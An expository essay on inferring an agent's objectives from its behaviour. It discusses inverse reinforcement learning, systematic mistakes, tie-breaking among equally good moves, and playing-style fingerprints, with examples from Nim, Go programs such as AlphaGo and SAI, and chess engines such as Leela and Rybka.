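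Another possibility is to assume the objective and infer the agent's beliefs. In a 2025 study that the survey cites, Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving in, and used the direction of each serve to infer what the servers believed about their chances. They treated a surprising serve as evidence of a mistaken belief, whereas an IRL method that assumed accurate beliefs would have treated it as evidence of an unusual preference.

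### Mistakes with a pattern

People's mistakes are often systematic. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked whether systematic mistakes help or hinder an observer who understands them. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control over random events. Each agent acted in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, and the observer calculated the probability of each reward function given the agent's behaviour.

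With records of 30 steps, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, each at its best setting, gave better inferences than perfect play; the exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. The researchers had expected perfect rationality to be the most informative. The advantage also depended on the amount of irrationality, and strong irrationality often made the inference worse.

A driving example shows how a mistake can help reveal an agent's objective. A far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they care much about speed, because that is the best plan either way. A short-sighted driver does the same if they care little about speed, but starts to overtake on the right if they care a lot. Because the short-sighted driver's mistake depends on their objective, an observer can learn about the objective from it.

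The benefit disappeared when the observer had the wrong model of the agent. An observer that treated a systematically irrational agent as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored the agent's behaviour and kept its initial guess. An observer that knew the kind of irrationality, but not its exact strength, still did better than one that assumed noise.

Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody has an independent record of what real people want. To check an inference against a person's true reward function, an experimenter would first have to infer that function, which requires a theory of the person's mistakes.

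### Trying to win, or failing to lose

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's objective from its pattern of mistakes. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy, and for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

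Four of the pairs that fit a perfect winner at normal Nim are:

| Planner | Objective | Why A leaves (1,1) at (1,3) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Take the last counter | It is the best move for that objective |
| Perfectly perverse | Avoid the last counter | It is the worst move for that objective |
| Greedy for immediate reward | Make the moves that A in fact makes | It is rewarded at once |
| Fixed moves, whatever the reward | None | It is the fixed move |

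The perverse planner can explain any agent's behavior. If a planner and a reward function produce some policy, reversing both produces the same policy, because the two reversals cancel. Watching the agent in more games doesn't help, because a player who always does the worst thing for its objective will do so in every game. This ambiguity is therefore harder to resolve than those of perfect play, some of which a new environment can remove.

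Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify the agent's objective either. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy. The last two pairs in the table are close to the shortest possible because each is just the policy with a few instructions added. Reversing a pair takes only a few more instructions, so simplicity can't distinguish an objective from its opposite.

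For people, they argue that the correct pair is longer than these degenerate ones because it would have to specify which choices are errors and how large each error is, including details such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this claim as a conjecture supported by examples. The formal results also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the correct pair had the shortest program. In Nim, "play perfectly for the last counter" is already a short program, so simplicity doesn't count against it, but "play as badly as possible to avoid the last counter" is almost as short.

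Observers therefore need what Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which objectives are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

Stuart Russell, one of the two computer scientists who introduced IRL, questioned whether the result matters in practice. He gave the example of a game that Garry Kasparov won against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, and argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake.

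Armstrong agreed about Kasparov but replied that when he played chess against his young daughter, he sometimes tried to lose without making it obvious, and sometimes failed because she missed the opportunity he had left her. Someone who saw only the moves might have concluded that he was playing to win. Kasparov's case is clear because he was a world champion playing a public match with $700,000 at stake, but the moves of a game don't show how much its prize is worth.

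Russell's example shows that the perverse explanation is often absurd. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that we can't recognise the absurdity from behaviour alone. We have plenty of other information about a famous chess player, but we may have very little about an unfamiliar agent.

Armstrong later proposed taking the missing assumptions from language models, which are trained on a great deal of human writing about what people want and why they act. When he described the match to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, its answer was that Kasparov definitely wanted to win. When he changed the opponent to Kasparov's daughter, its answer was that Kasparov probably cared more about encouraging her. These few trials suggest that GPT-3 could take the setting into account, but they didn't require it to infer anything from chess moves. Armstrong also warned that the method works on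 descriptions of behaviour, and that a model's use of a phrase such as "human flourishing" might not match what people mean by it.

One reader doubted that written statements about other people's goals are accurate enough to learn from. The reader suggested instead using the language model to predict what a person with each candidate goal would do, then comparing the predictions with what the observed person did. This is closer to IRL, with the language model as the planner.

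### When the model of mistakes is wrong

No observer will have an exact model of a player's mistakes, so it matters how much error an inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate answer this for the three standard models:

| Assumed model | To recover the optimal moves | To recover the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | The player must choose the optimal moves most often in every position and every other move at least sometimes | The model may be wrong only about β |
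| Entropy-regularised | No simple condition | The model may be wrong only about the weight on the entropy bonus |
| Perfect play | No error is tolerable | Impossible in general, even if the model is right |

The condition for recovering the optimal moves under the Boltzmann model is fairly easy to meet. If A usually moves from (1,3) to (1,1) but makes its mistakes out of habit, perhaps by reaching for the nearest pile, the observer will misjudge how bad each mistake is but still identify the best move. The condition fails if A makes a systematic error. For example, if A wants the last counter but miscounts single piles, and so usually moves from (1,3) to (1), the observer will infer that A wants to avoid the last counter.

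Wrong assumptions about which moves a player considered can cause similar errors. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who picks a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to evaluate the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't know this will wrongly infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the shopper's true reward ranks their choice as the worst of the options the robot assumes they considered, and the robot updates strongly towards the opposite reward.

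Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models is guaranteed to recover the optimal moves if the observer is even slightly wrong about where moves lead. A wrong discount factor also removes the guarantee, except in environments where the player's moves don't affect what happens next. In Nim, an observer loses the guarantee by assuming that B plays at random when B has some habit that A knows about.

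Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also consider models whose predicted policy is always close to the real one. Even then, the inferred reward can be as far from the truth as their measure allows. Their proof relies on players who are close to indifferent. Someone who very slightly wants the last counter and someone who very slightly wants to avoid it both play almost at random, so a tiny error in the model is enough to mistake one objective for its opposite. They suggest excluding such weak preferences, which seems reasonable for a player who has shown some skill. Even so, they conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

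Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct cases where a small error in the model ruins the inference, but only by altering the player's behaviour at exactly the moves in the observer's record, which they think is unlikely to happen by accident. Under one assumption, they prove that the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model, averaged over the positions the player visits. The assumption is roughly that as the reward for something rises, an option that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. Some simple navigation problems violate it, but many of the biases they simulated did not. In their tests on grid worlds and a lunar landing game, including tests with data from real people, small errors in the model led to only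 small errors in the reward.

The two results differ mainly in their assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify the reward if the model were right, and their bound is useful only when the model is close to the truth. The bound gives some reassurance to an observer who knows that A is trying to win and is unsure how often A makes mistakes, but none to an observer who might have mistaken a father trying to lose for a player trying to win.

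## What does the choice among equally good moves reveal?

A mistake leaves a player worse off, and an observer can learn from how much worse. Choosing between tied moves makes no such difference, so the reason for the choice has to come from outside the objective that created the tie. For example, in Nim with heaps of 1, 3 and 3 counters, three of the seven legal moves win, whether the rules say that taking the last counter wins or loses. If A takes the single counter, there are at least four possible reasons.

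A may have a secondary objective, such as a preference for equal piles, that guides its moves only when the choice doesn't affect whether it wins. A may expect B to handle one position worse than another. The choice may also result from how A finds its moves. A program that checks the piles from left to right and plays the first winning move will take the single counter without considering the other two. Or A may have chosen at random.

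A's choice among equally good moves may reflect a secondary objective, which is part of what A wants, or A's expectations about B. It may also be an artefact of how somebody wrote the program, or it may be random and reveal nothing. Since all four can lead to the same move, an observer needs some theory of how A breaks ties before treating the move as evidence.

### Counting the tied moves

The simplest theory is that perfect players break ties at random. If the optimal move set has k members, each has probability 1/k, and every other move has probability zero. Multiplying the probabilities of the player's moves over a whole game gives the likelihood of an objective, which is the probability that a player with that objective would have made exactly those moves. The ratio of two objectives' likelihoods is the factor by which the game should change the observer's odds between them.

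For the Nim game from (3,4,5), suppose that A finishes by leaving (1,1):

| A's position | Indifferent | Wants the last counter | Wants to avoid the last counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,4,5) | 1/12 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,4,2) | 1/7 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,3) | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole game | 1/336 | 1 | 0 |

B's moves don't affect the comparison, because their probabilities are the same whatever A wants. After two moves, the evidence favours each of the opposed objectives over indifference by 84 to 1, but doesn't favour one objective over the other. The third move rules one of them out. An observer who initially thought A was 100 times as likely to be indifferent as to want the last counter would then favour the last counter by about 3 to 1.

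Unlike Ng and Russell's test, this calculation can provide evidence that a player is not indifferent when the player finds the only good move among twelve, because a player choosing at random would seldom find it.

The same arithmetic favours narrow objectives over broad ones. At (1,3,3), a player who only wants to win takes the single counter a third of the time, while a player who also likes equal piles always takes it. If A takes it in ten games out of ten, the evidence favours the second objective by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. An objective made to fit A's moves would do at least as well, so the observer still needs a prior that counts against such objectives. The calculation also assumes that players choose at random among moves they consider equally good.

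### Twenty openings in the centre

The calculation can go badly wrong in tic-tac-toe. All nine opening moves lead to a draw with perfect play, so a player who wants not to lose and breaks ties at random opens in the centre one time in nine, while a player who wants to occupy the centre opens there every time. After twenty centre openings in a row, the likelihood ratio is 9²⁰ to 1, or about 12 billion billion to 1, in favour of "wants the centre" over "wants not to lose".

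But a program whose only objective is to avoid losing will produce the same record if its list of squares begins with the centre and it switches only to a strictly better move. Such lists are common because a search runs faster when it tries likely good moves first. The number 9²⁰ comes from treating the twenty games as independent evidence. For a program with a fixed list, the first opening determines the other nineteen, so repeating the game adds no evidence.

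Even a small chance that the player follows a fixed list limits how strong the evidence can become. Suppose the observer thinks that 1% of players who want not to lose follow a fixed list, and that each of the nine squares is equally likely to be first on it. The probability of twenty centre openings from a player who wants not to lose is then at least 0.01 × 1/9, or 1 in 900. The evidence for "wants the centre" therefore cannot exceed 900 to 1, however many games the observer watches. If fixed lists always start with the centre, the limit is 100 to 1.

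Other positions with equally good moves can show whether a player chooses from a fixed list. The four corner replies to a centre opening differ only by rotation, so a program that replies in the top left corner twenty times out of twenty is almost certainly following an order that has nothing to do with its objective. An observer who sees this should give much less weight to the program's habit of opening in the centre.

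### Go programs that give points away

Strong Go programs have chosen among equally good moves in public games, and people disagreed about what the choices meant. In Go, two players place stones on a grid and compete to surround territory. The second player, White, receives a bonus called komi, usually 7.5 points, and the half point rules out draws. Whoever has more points at the end wins, and the margin doesn't matter.

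To build AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, Silver, Huang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict expert moves, adjusted it to win games of self-play, and then trained another network to predict the winner (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). The self-play stages counted only wins and losses, so a win by half a point had the same value as a win by fifty.

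In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top player in the world, by half a point. According to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained that the program tries to maximise its probability of winning and takes "the most certain path to victory, with less risk". Okun reported that professionals at the same event said it tended to play slowly when ahead. They thought a version with a three-stone head start might give its opponent ample opportunities to catch up.

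Hassabis's explanation suggests that AlphaGo lost points because it played cautiously. Go players had been arguing about this since the match with Lee Sedol, for example in RobertJasiek and Kirby's forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* (2016). Kirby thought AlphaGo gave up points to make the rest of the game more predictable. Bill Spight replied that many moves such programs make when ahead don't look safe, and that in the endgame they just look silly. Spight argued that a bigger lead is usually safer because it leaves room for a later misreading. Someone else suspected that AlphaGo had simply miscalculated, after it threw away about five points in the second game.

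A cautious player gives up points only in return for something, such as the removal of a threat. Spight suggested that a program could play safe by finding its opponent's most troublesome move and playing there first. An indifferent player, by contrast, may give up points for nothing as long as the win isn't in danger.

A model of winning chances shows when each explanation applies. Morandin, Amato and colleagues developed it for their own Go program, SAI, which they introduced in *SAI* (2019) on a 7×7 board. They write the probability of winning from a position as

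P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

where α is the player's expected lead on the board, x is any bonus the player receives, including komi, and β measures how settled the lead is. (This β has nothing to do with the inverse temperature of a noisy player.) Suppose that β is 1. In a level game, losing one point lowers the probability of winning from 50% to 27%. For a player who is ten points ahead, losing one point lowers it from 99.995% to 99.988%. In a longer version of their second paper, Morandin and colleagues compare this flat region to the "vanishing gradient" problem in training neural networks, where the signal that should guide learning becomes too small to use.

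When the program is far ahead, most reasonable moves are almost tied, so the search procedure determines which one it plays. Leela Zero is an open-source program based on the design of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor. It explores continuations one at a time, each time choosing the move with the highest sum of estimated winning chance and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves that its network rates highly and smaller for moves it has already explored often. When two moves have the same estimated winning chance, only the bonus separates them, so the search explores each in proportion to its network rating. In match games, Leela Zero then plays the move it has explored most. For the first moves of its training games, it picks a move at random, favoring those it has explored more.

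So in match games the network's habits break the tie, while in training the choice also depends partly on chance. These habits can reinforce themselves, because training adjusts the network to match how often the search explored each move. An observer who saw a preference for narrow victories in Leela Zero's play would be mistaking the effects of this process for an objective.

### What changed when a program valued the score

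One possible remedy, rewarding a program for its margin of victory, changes the main objective. A program that maximised its average score would prefer a 10% chance of winning by 60 points and a 90% chance of losing by 1 to a certain win by half a point, because the gamble averages 5.1 points. Morandin and colleagues argue that a score reward would weaken play for this reason.

SAI keeps the probability of winning but calculates it as if the game were closer than it is. Its network estimates both α and β. To train the network on unusual leads, the researchers started some training games from the middle of earlier ones and adjusted komi so that both sides had an even chance. When SAI is ahead, it can average its winning chances over a range of imaginary handicaps. Moves that were nearly tied at a ten-point lead are no longer tied when their winning chances are calculated for a lead of one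 or two.

In a second paper, also titled *SAI*, Morandin and colleagues (2020) tested this on a 9×9 board by playing the same three strong networks with and without imaginary handicaps. The table gives the averages for games in which the strong network played White and used the handicap only when it estimated its chance of winning to be above 50%.

| Opponent | Imaginary handicap | Games won | Average margin in those wins |
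|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker network | None | 97.2% | 7.5 points |
| Weaker network | Mild | 97.7% | 17.7 points |
| Weaker network | Strong | 90.7% | 36.2 points |
| Itself | None | 69.2% | 8.9 points |
| Itself | Mild | 64.2% | 17.5 points |
| Itself | Strong | 52.5% | 22.4 points |

Against the weaker network, the mild handicap raised the program's margin by ten points a game without reducing its wins. Giving up those points had therefore not made winning any safer, which supports the view that the program was indifferent to them. Against an equal opponent, the program won five fewer games in every hundred with the same handicap, so giving up some of those points had made winning safer. When the researchers applied the mild handicap only while the program's chance of winning was above 70%, its margin against an equal opponent still rose by 7.6 points, and the fall in wins was too small to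 distinguish from random variation.

Both sides of the forum dispute were partly right. A program that maximises its probability of winning will give up points for safety while the game is in doubt, and may lose points needlessly once the outcome is clear. The experiments tested SAI on a small board, and nobody outside DeepMind could run them on AlphaGo. But the results fit Spight's complaint about silly endgame moves, because a leader's win is most secure in the endgame.

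Morandin and colleagues also asked two strong amateurs to judge 40 games without knowing who had played them. Leela Zero had won 20 of them and SAI, playing with an imaginary handicap, had won the other 20, all against the same weaker network. Leela Zero's average margin was 6.3 points and SAI's was 16.0. The judges found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's games, compared with 11 of Leela Zero's. Yet when the two programs played each other 400 times, Leela Zero won 359 games. Ranking them by the quality of their endgames would have put the weaker player first, because the judges were scoring an objective that Leela Zero didn't have.

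### Quick wins, slow wins and a sacrificed queen

Chess programs have the same trouble with won games. Leela Chess Zero, which applies the AlphaGo method to chess, used to "shuffle" in winning positions, moving its pieces back and forth without making progress. A contributor to the forum thread *Lc0 ... the GOOD and the BAD* traced this to the program's search, which gives every winning line the same value, and suggested a tiny bonus for shorter wins.

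Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) introduced a more elaborate version of this idea. The program's network gained an extra output, the moves-left head, which predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers hoped it would lead the search towards shorter wins and reduce shuffling. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* gives the bonus based on this prediction a default maximum of 0.03, on a scale where a certain win is 1 and a certain loss is −1. The bonus applies only when the program's estimate is above 0.80 or below −0.80, so the program favours shorter games when it is winning comfortably and longer games when it is losing badly.

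The bonus can also outweigh a small difference in winning chances, so it isn't quite a tie-breaking rule. If one move has an estimated value of 0.95 and another 0.94, Leela may choose the second because it shortens the game. An observer who assumed that speed mattered only when moves were exactly tied would conclude that Leela had misjudged the position.

Chess endgames allow an exact comparison, because databases called tablebases hold strong solutions for endgames with up to seven pieces. Their makers have measured progress towards a win in several ways. Distance to mate counts the moves until checkmate. Distance to conversion counts the moves until checkmate or until the winning side reaches a simpler won endgame, usually by a capture. Distance to zeroing counts the moves until checkmate or until the next capture or pawn move. Captures and pawn moves matter because they reset to zero the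 count for the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after each side has made fifty moves without either.

These measures can favor very different winning moves. *DTM50* (Sven and Nordlandia, 2019) discusses a position in which White has a queen and two knights against a single pawn. If White moves the king to b6, Black has one legal reply and White mates on the next move. But the move with the shortest distance to zeroing gives the queen away. Black must capture it immediately, which resets the count, and White can still force mate with the two knights, though not until move 85. Houdini 4, one of the strongest chess programs of its time, gave up the queen when it used a tablebase that measures distance to zeroing.

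Both moves win, so both are optimal for a player who only wants to win. Houdini chose its move because its programmers had given it a safeguard against the fifty-move rule, and it applied the safeguard in a position where the rule posed no danger. Someone watching might have wrongly thought that it was toying with its opponent or trying to lose.

No single measure always gives natural play. *Deepest Chess Win Revisited* (2000) compares endgames where minimising the distance to mate leads to strange moves and endgames where minimising the distance to conversion does. It also notes that strictly following either measure can turn a win into a draw under the fifty-move rule. Tamplin and Haworth observe that tables of distance to mate are the most widely used, although human players more often aim for a conversion first. A human player may therefore choose a winning move because it is the easiest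 to calculate, in which case the choice isn't evidence of whether the player wants the game to last.

Players can also narrow their moves by applying an ordered list of criteria, as a contributor to *(for Guy Haworth?) Shortest legal mate* describes. White might keep only the moves with the shortest distance to mate, and then, among those, the ones with the shortest distance to conversion. Black might use a different list. An observer can see a criterion's effect only in positions where all the earlier criteria leave a tie. From a record with few such positions, the observer can learn the first criterion on the list but hardly anything about the third.

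Even a complete list of an agent's choices among equally good moves may reflect a setting that a user can change. Leela has an option, off by default, that restricts it to the winning moves with the shortest distance to zeroing. Switching it on changes how the program breaks ties in won endgames without changing what its network has learned about winning.

### What the player expects of the opponent

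If a perfect player cares only about the result, its beliefs about the opponent give it no reason to prefer one winning move to another, because each of them wins against any opponent. At (1,3,3), A would have reason to consider B's weaknesses only if A doubted its own ability to finish the game. In drawn and lost positions, a player can get a better result only if the opponent makes a mistake, so beliefs about the opponent matter more.

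In the Nim game from (3,4,5), B has to move at (1,4,5), where all ten moves lose to perfect play. Suppose B thinks that A will choose its next move at random. Whatever B does, A will have exactly one winning reply, and the number of legal replies equals the number of counters left. B should therefore take one counter, from any pile, which gives A one chance in nine of finding the winning reply. Taking the whole pile of 5 would give A one chance in five. In the actual game B took three counters, which gave A one chance in seven, so B wasn't minimizing A's chance of finding the winning reply.

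If B had taken a single counter, the observer still couldn't have been sure that B was setting a trap. A player who wants the game to last, or a program that lists the smallest moves first, would also take one counter. More games of three-pile Nim wouldn't distinguish a trap-setter from a player who wants to leave as many counters as possible. From a lost position with a pile of more than one counter, every move leaves the opponent exactly one winning reply, so the best trap is always to take one counter, which also leaves the most counters.

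This is because when B makes a pile smaller, the leftmost binary digit that changes must go from 1 to 0. Every column was even before the move, so exactly one of the other two piles has a 1 in that column, and A can return to a safe combination only by reducing that pile. The misère version gives the same count, because a position with a single big pile also has just one winning move.

Changing the opponent is more useful. Leela Chess Zero has a setting called contempt, which is the number of Elo rating points by which the program should assume it is stronger than its opponent. Users can set it for each opponent by name or let the program calculate it from the players' ratings. The program then adjusts its estimates of how often a position will end in a win, a draw or a loss. Leela may accept a draw against an equal opponent and avoid the same draw against a much weaker one, even though its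 preferences among the three results haven't changed. An observer who pooled the two games would see an inconsistent preference for draws. If the observer knows who the opponents were, the difference suggests that Leela's choice depends on its beliefs about them, because a fixed list of moves would give the same choice against both.

### Friendly and hostile ties

In the games so far, one player's gain is the other's loss, so moves that lead to equal results for one player also do so for the other. A player therefore can't be kind or spiteful by choosing between them. This becomes possible when each player has a separate score, because moves that are tied for one player can then differ for the other.

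*Tie-breaking in self interest cumulative subtraction games* (Bhagat, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with one heap of pebbles. Two players, Alice and Bob, take turns removing pebbles and keep what they remove. The number removed each turn must be on a fixed list, and the game ends when the next player has no legal move. Each player wants as many pebbles as possible and doesn't care how many the other gets.

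Suppose the heap has 14 pebbles and the players may remove 3 or 5 at a time. If Alice starts by taking 3, then under best play Bob takes 3, Alice takes 5 and Bob takes 3, so Alice ends with 8 pebbles and Bob with 6. If Alice starts by taking 5, Bob takes 5 and Alice takes 3, which leaves one pebble that nobody can remove. Alice again has 8, but Bob has only 5. The two opening moves are equally good for Alice, and her choice between them decides whether Bob gets the extra pebble.

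Bhagat and colleagues require each player to commit publicly, before the game starts, to a convention for breaking ties between equally good moves. A friendly player breaks every tie in the opponent's favour, and an antagonistic player breaks every tie against the opponent. The convention must apply in every position, regardless of earlier play. This commitment is necessary because Alice can't work out what a move is worth to her without knowing how Bob will break his own ties later. If Bob's tie-breaking were hidden or random, the usual method of working backward from the end of the game would not give a definite answer.

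In games with two permitted numbers, both players provably do at least as well when both are friendly as when both are antagonistic. A player who switches from friendly to antagonistic, while the other stays the same, also provably ends up with the same number of pebbles. An observer who sees spite in these games therefore can't explain it as a way of getting more pebbles.

That inference is unsafe when three or more numbers are permitted. If the players may remove 4, 5 or 9, for example, a player can occasionally gain by switching to the antagonistic convention, so hostile tie-breaking could be a way to score more. The researchers conjecture that two friendly players still never do worse than two antagonistic ones. Their numerical searches support this, but they have no proof.

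Alice's first move from a heap of 14 settles whether she is friendly or antagonistic, but only if the observer already knows that she is one or the other. Other explanations may be possible. For example, a program that considers the largest removal first and keeps it unless it finds a better move will take 5 pebbles, and Bob will lose one pebble because of the order in which the program checks moves.

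### Habits as evidence of a goal

A player's stable habit of breaking ties in a certain way can help an observer infer the player's objective, even if the observer doesn't know why the player has that habit, as long as the habit differs from one objective to another.

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) uses habits in this way for goal recognition, which means inferring from the first part of a person's route which of several known goals they are pursuing. In its example, a person's grocery shop is to the northeast and their workplace is to the southeast. Two routes to the shop are equally short, but the person nearly always goes north first, through a park. One morning they set off to the east. An observer who assumes only that people take shortest paths can't tell which place they are going to, because a shortest path to either can start by going east.

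If the person breaks ties at random, they walk east first half the time for either destination, so seeing them do so favours neither. If they go through the park on 95% of trips to the shop but have no habit on the way to work, they walk east first on 5% of trips to the shop and 50% of trips to work. Seeing them walk east first then favours work by ten to one.

GRAIL learns such habits from examples. For each candidate goal, it trains a policy to imitate earlier journeys towards that goal. Given the start of a new journey, it compares each step with what each policy would have done and picks the goal whose policy matches best. It does not need to infer a reward function for the park.

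To test this, the researchers built a small grid world with two goals. Each goal had several shortest paths, but the journeys they generated to it always followed the same one. Given the first 20% to 40% of a journey, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal every time. GRAQL, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each move towards each goal, scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on a measure where 1 is perfect, no better than guessing.

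GRAQL had its own tie-breaking bias. During training, it mostly explored the route east and then north to the first goal, whereas the simulated traveller went north and then east. So the observer's method can introduce an artefact, just as the agent can.

The perfect scores come from a test designed around the problem GRAIL addresses, with artificial habits that never varied. When the journeys were optimal, with no deliberate bias, neither method was consistently better. With two candidate goals and the first 10% of the journey visible, GRAQL scored 0.80 and the versions of GRAIL scored between 0.66 and 0.73. With six goals and 30% visible, the best version of GRAIL scored 0.92 and GRAQL scored 0.87.

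GRAIL also has to choose from a fixed list of goals, and Elhadad and colleagues did not test it in environments that had changed since the habits formed. More basically, it needs example journeys already labelled with their goals. The park habit is informative because the observer has watched this person go to the shop before and knew then that the shop was the goal. To learn from A's move at (1,3,3) in the same way, the observer would need earlier games in which they knew which version of Nim A was trying to win, and A's habits would have to differ between the two versions. If A always takes the single counter in both versions, seeing it do so leaves the objective as uncertain as before.

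## Does a recognisable playing style reveal the objective?

A player's style is the set of regularities that distinguish the player's choices from those of others of similar strength. Style can identify a player even when nobody knows the reasons for it. Chess programmers use it to detect copied programs, and researchers have used it to pick out one person among tens of thousands. If style depended mainly on what a player wants, recognising it would make the objective much easier to infer.

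### Fingerprints from matching moves

The simplest fingerprint is a list of the moves a program chooses in a fixed set of positions. To compare two programs, we count how often they choose the same move. The chess programmer Don Dailey reported such a comparison in *Clone detection test* in January 2010. He used 1,000 positions that he and Larry Kaufman had put together to compare the playing styles of programs and humans. Few of the positions had an obvious tactical solution, so the choice of move depended more on preference than on strength. Each program had a tenth of a second per move, except one extra copy of the open-source program Stockfish, which had a quarter of a second.

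| Pair of programs | Same move, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 1.6 with 0.1 and 0.25 seconds | 846 |
| Robbolito and Ippolit | 734 |
| Rybka and Robbolito | 655 |
| Stockfish 1.6 and its forerunner Glaurung | 595 |
| Rybka and Doch 1.2 | 594 |
| Stockfish 1.6 and Rybka | 554 |
| Stockfish 1.6 and Komodo | 519 |

Rybka was one of the strongest programs of the time, and many people regarded Robbolito and Ippolit as copies of it. Dailey found that a cut-off just above 594 correctly classified every pair of programs as related or unrelated. But he chose the cut-off after seeing the results, and the gap between the two classes was a single position. He described the test as crude and made no scientific claims for it.

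An extra copy of Stockfish was given more time to check whether the test was measuring strength. The extra time brought Stockfish closer to Rybka's level but raised their agreement only from 554 positions to 565, so strength explains little of the pattern. The objective explains none of it, because all of these programs play to win, yet unrelated programs chose different moves in more than 40% of the positions.

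Dailey later released a tool, Sim03, with 8,238 positions. By 2019, programs searched so deeply that they tended to find the same moves, which made the tool worse at telling them apart. In *Similarity Report 2019 Addendum*, Whittington and Schröder (2019) describe tests that avoid this problem by letting each program look only one move ahead. This isolates the program's evaluation function, which estimates who is winning without calculating further. The original comparison used Simex, a successor to Sim03, and covered 135 programs. Those that seemed independent agreed on 35 to 40% of moves. The testers flagged programs with more than 60% agreement as possible derivatives. They called this threshold arbitrary; it was a compromise between people who wanted 55% and people who wanted 65%.

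A single program's playing style also changes over time. Versions of Stockfish about one year apart agreed on 74% of moves, those five years apart on 50%, and those nine years apart on 39%. The versions nine years apart agreed no more often than unrelated programs do, although both had the objective of winning.

When Whittington and Schröder repeated the tests with 160,000 positions, they found that Komodo had gradually become less similar to Stockfish, then about 15 percentage points more similar with versions 9 and 10. This increase appeared in openings, middlegames and endgames. It is good evidence that Komodo's evaluation function had changed, but it doesn't show whether the programmers had borrowed from Stockfish or reached similar ideas independently.

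These fingerprints are clearest when programs look one move ahead and fainter when they search deeply, which is when they pursue the win most effectively. Much of a chess program's style therefore comes from the rough estimates it uses because it can't calculate to the end of the game. But deeper search does not always remove the differences. Levene and Bar-Ilan (2005), in *Comparing move choices of chess search engines*, gave Fritz 8 and Junior 9 up to 30 minutes per position and still found that their choices differed substantially. Newer programs, which evaluate positions with neural networks, also vary. In FireFather's *sim03* results, Stockfish 15 matched the previous version on 64% of moves, while the program Mayhem matched its nearest relative on only 31%.

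### Same style, opposite objectives

In Nim, we can separate the effects of style and objective exactly. Suppose a program's objective is to take the last counter. It checks the piles from left to right and plays the first winning move it finds. If no move wins, it takes one counter from the leftmost non-empty pile. We can compare this program with one that has the same objective but works from right to left, and with another that works from left to right but has the objective of avoiding the last counter.

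The table shows how often each agrees with the original program in the 119 positions that can occur from (3,4,5).

| Compared with the original program | All 119 positions | The 29 ties with a choice of piles | The 36 separating positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same objective, opposite search order | 90 (76%) | 0 | 36 |
| Opposite objective, same search order | 83 (70%) | 29 | 0 |

Of the 29 ties, 12 are positions with three winning moves and 17 are positions where every move loses for a player who wants the last counter. Each pile has at most one winning move, so in the 12 positions the programs that search in opposite directions choose different piles. They also choose different piles in the 17 lost positions, each of which has at least two piles left. The program that avoids the last counter makes the same choices as the original in all 29 ties and differs from it only in the separating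 positions.

Dailey chose positions in which preference mattered more than strength. The closest equivalent in Nim is a test made up of the 29 ties, which would classify the two programs with opposite objectives as clones and the two with the same objective as unrelated. A test made up of the separating positions would do the reverse. Over all the positions, the two agreement rates are too similar for an observer to tell from the percentages alone which program shared the original's objective.

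### What Rybka shared with Fruit

Move matching is better at detecting a common origin, although even there people have interpreted the same data differently. In *Pairwise Analysis of Chess Engine Move Selections* (2011), Hair compared 37 programs that did not closely resemble one another. To offset differences in strength, he doubled a program's thinking time for every 100 Elo points it was below the strongest. The 666 pairs agreed on 45.7% of moves on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points.

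Hair then compared other programs with this group. Rybka 1.0 Beta agreed with Fruit 2.1 on 56.9% of moves, 4.7 standard deviations above the average. The result was awkward because Fruit's author, Fabien Letouzey, had published its source code a few months before Rybka 1.0 Beta appeared, and later versions of Rybka had won four world championships. Several other programs agreed with Fruit even more often, including Loop 2007, at 71.1%. Hair wrote that his data were "no proof of anything" and that interpreting them required other information.

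Two analysts whom Hair respected then reached opposite conclusions about Rybka, as he later recounted in *Adam Hair's article on Pairwise comparison of engines*. Miguel Ballicora arranged the programs in a family tree, using methods that biologists use for species, and concluded that the similarity was not unreasonable. Mark Watkins refined Hair's own method and concluded that early versions of Rybka matched Fruit abnormally often. Ballicora looked at which programs clustered together, while Watkins looked at how far one pair stood out from the rest. Hair thought the data showed that Fruit had influenced Rybka, but nothing more.

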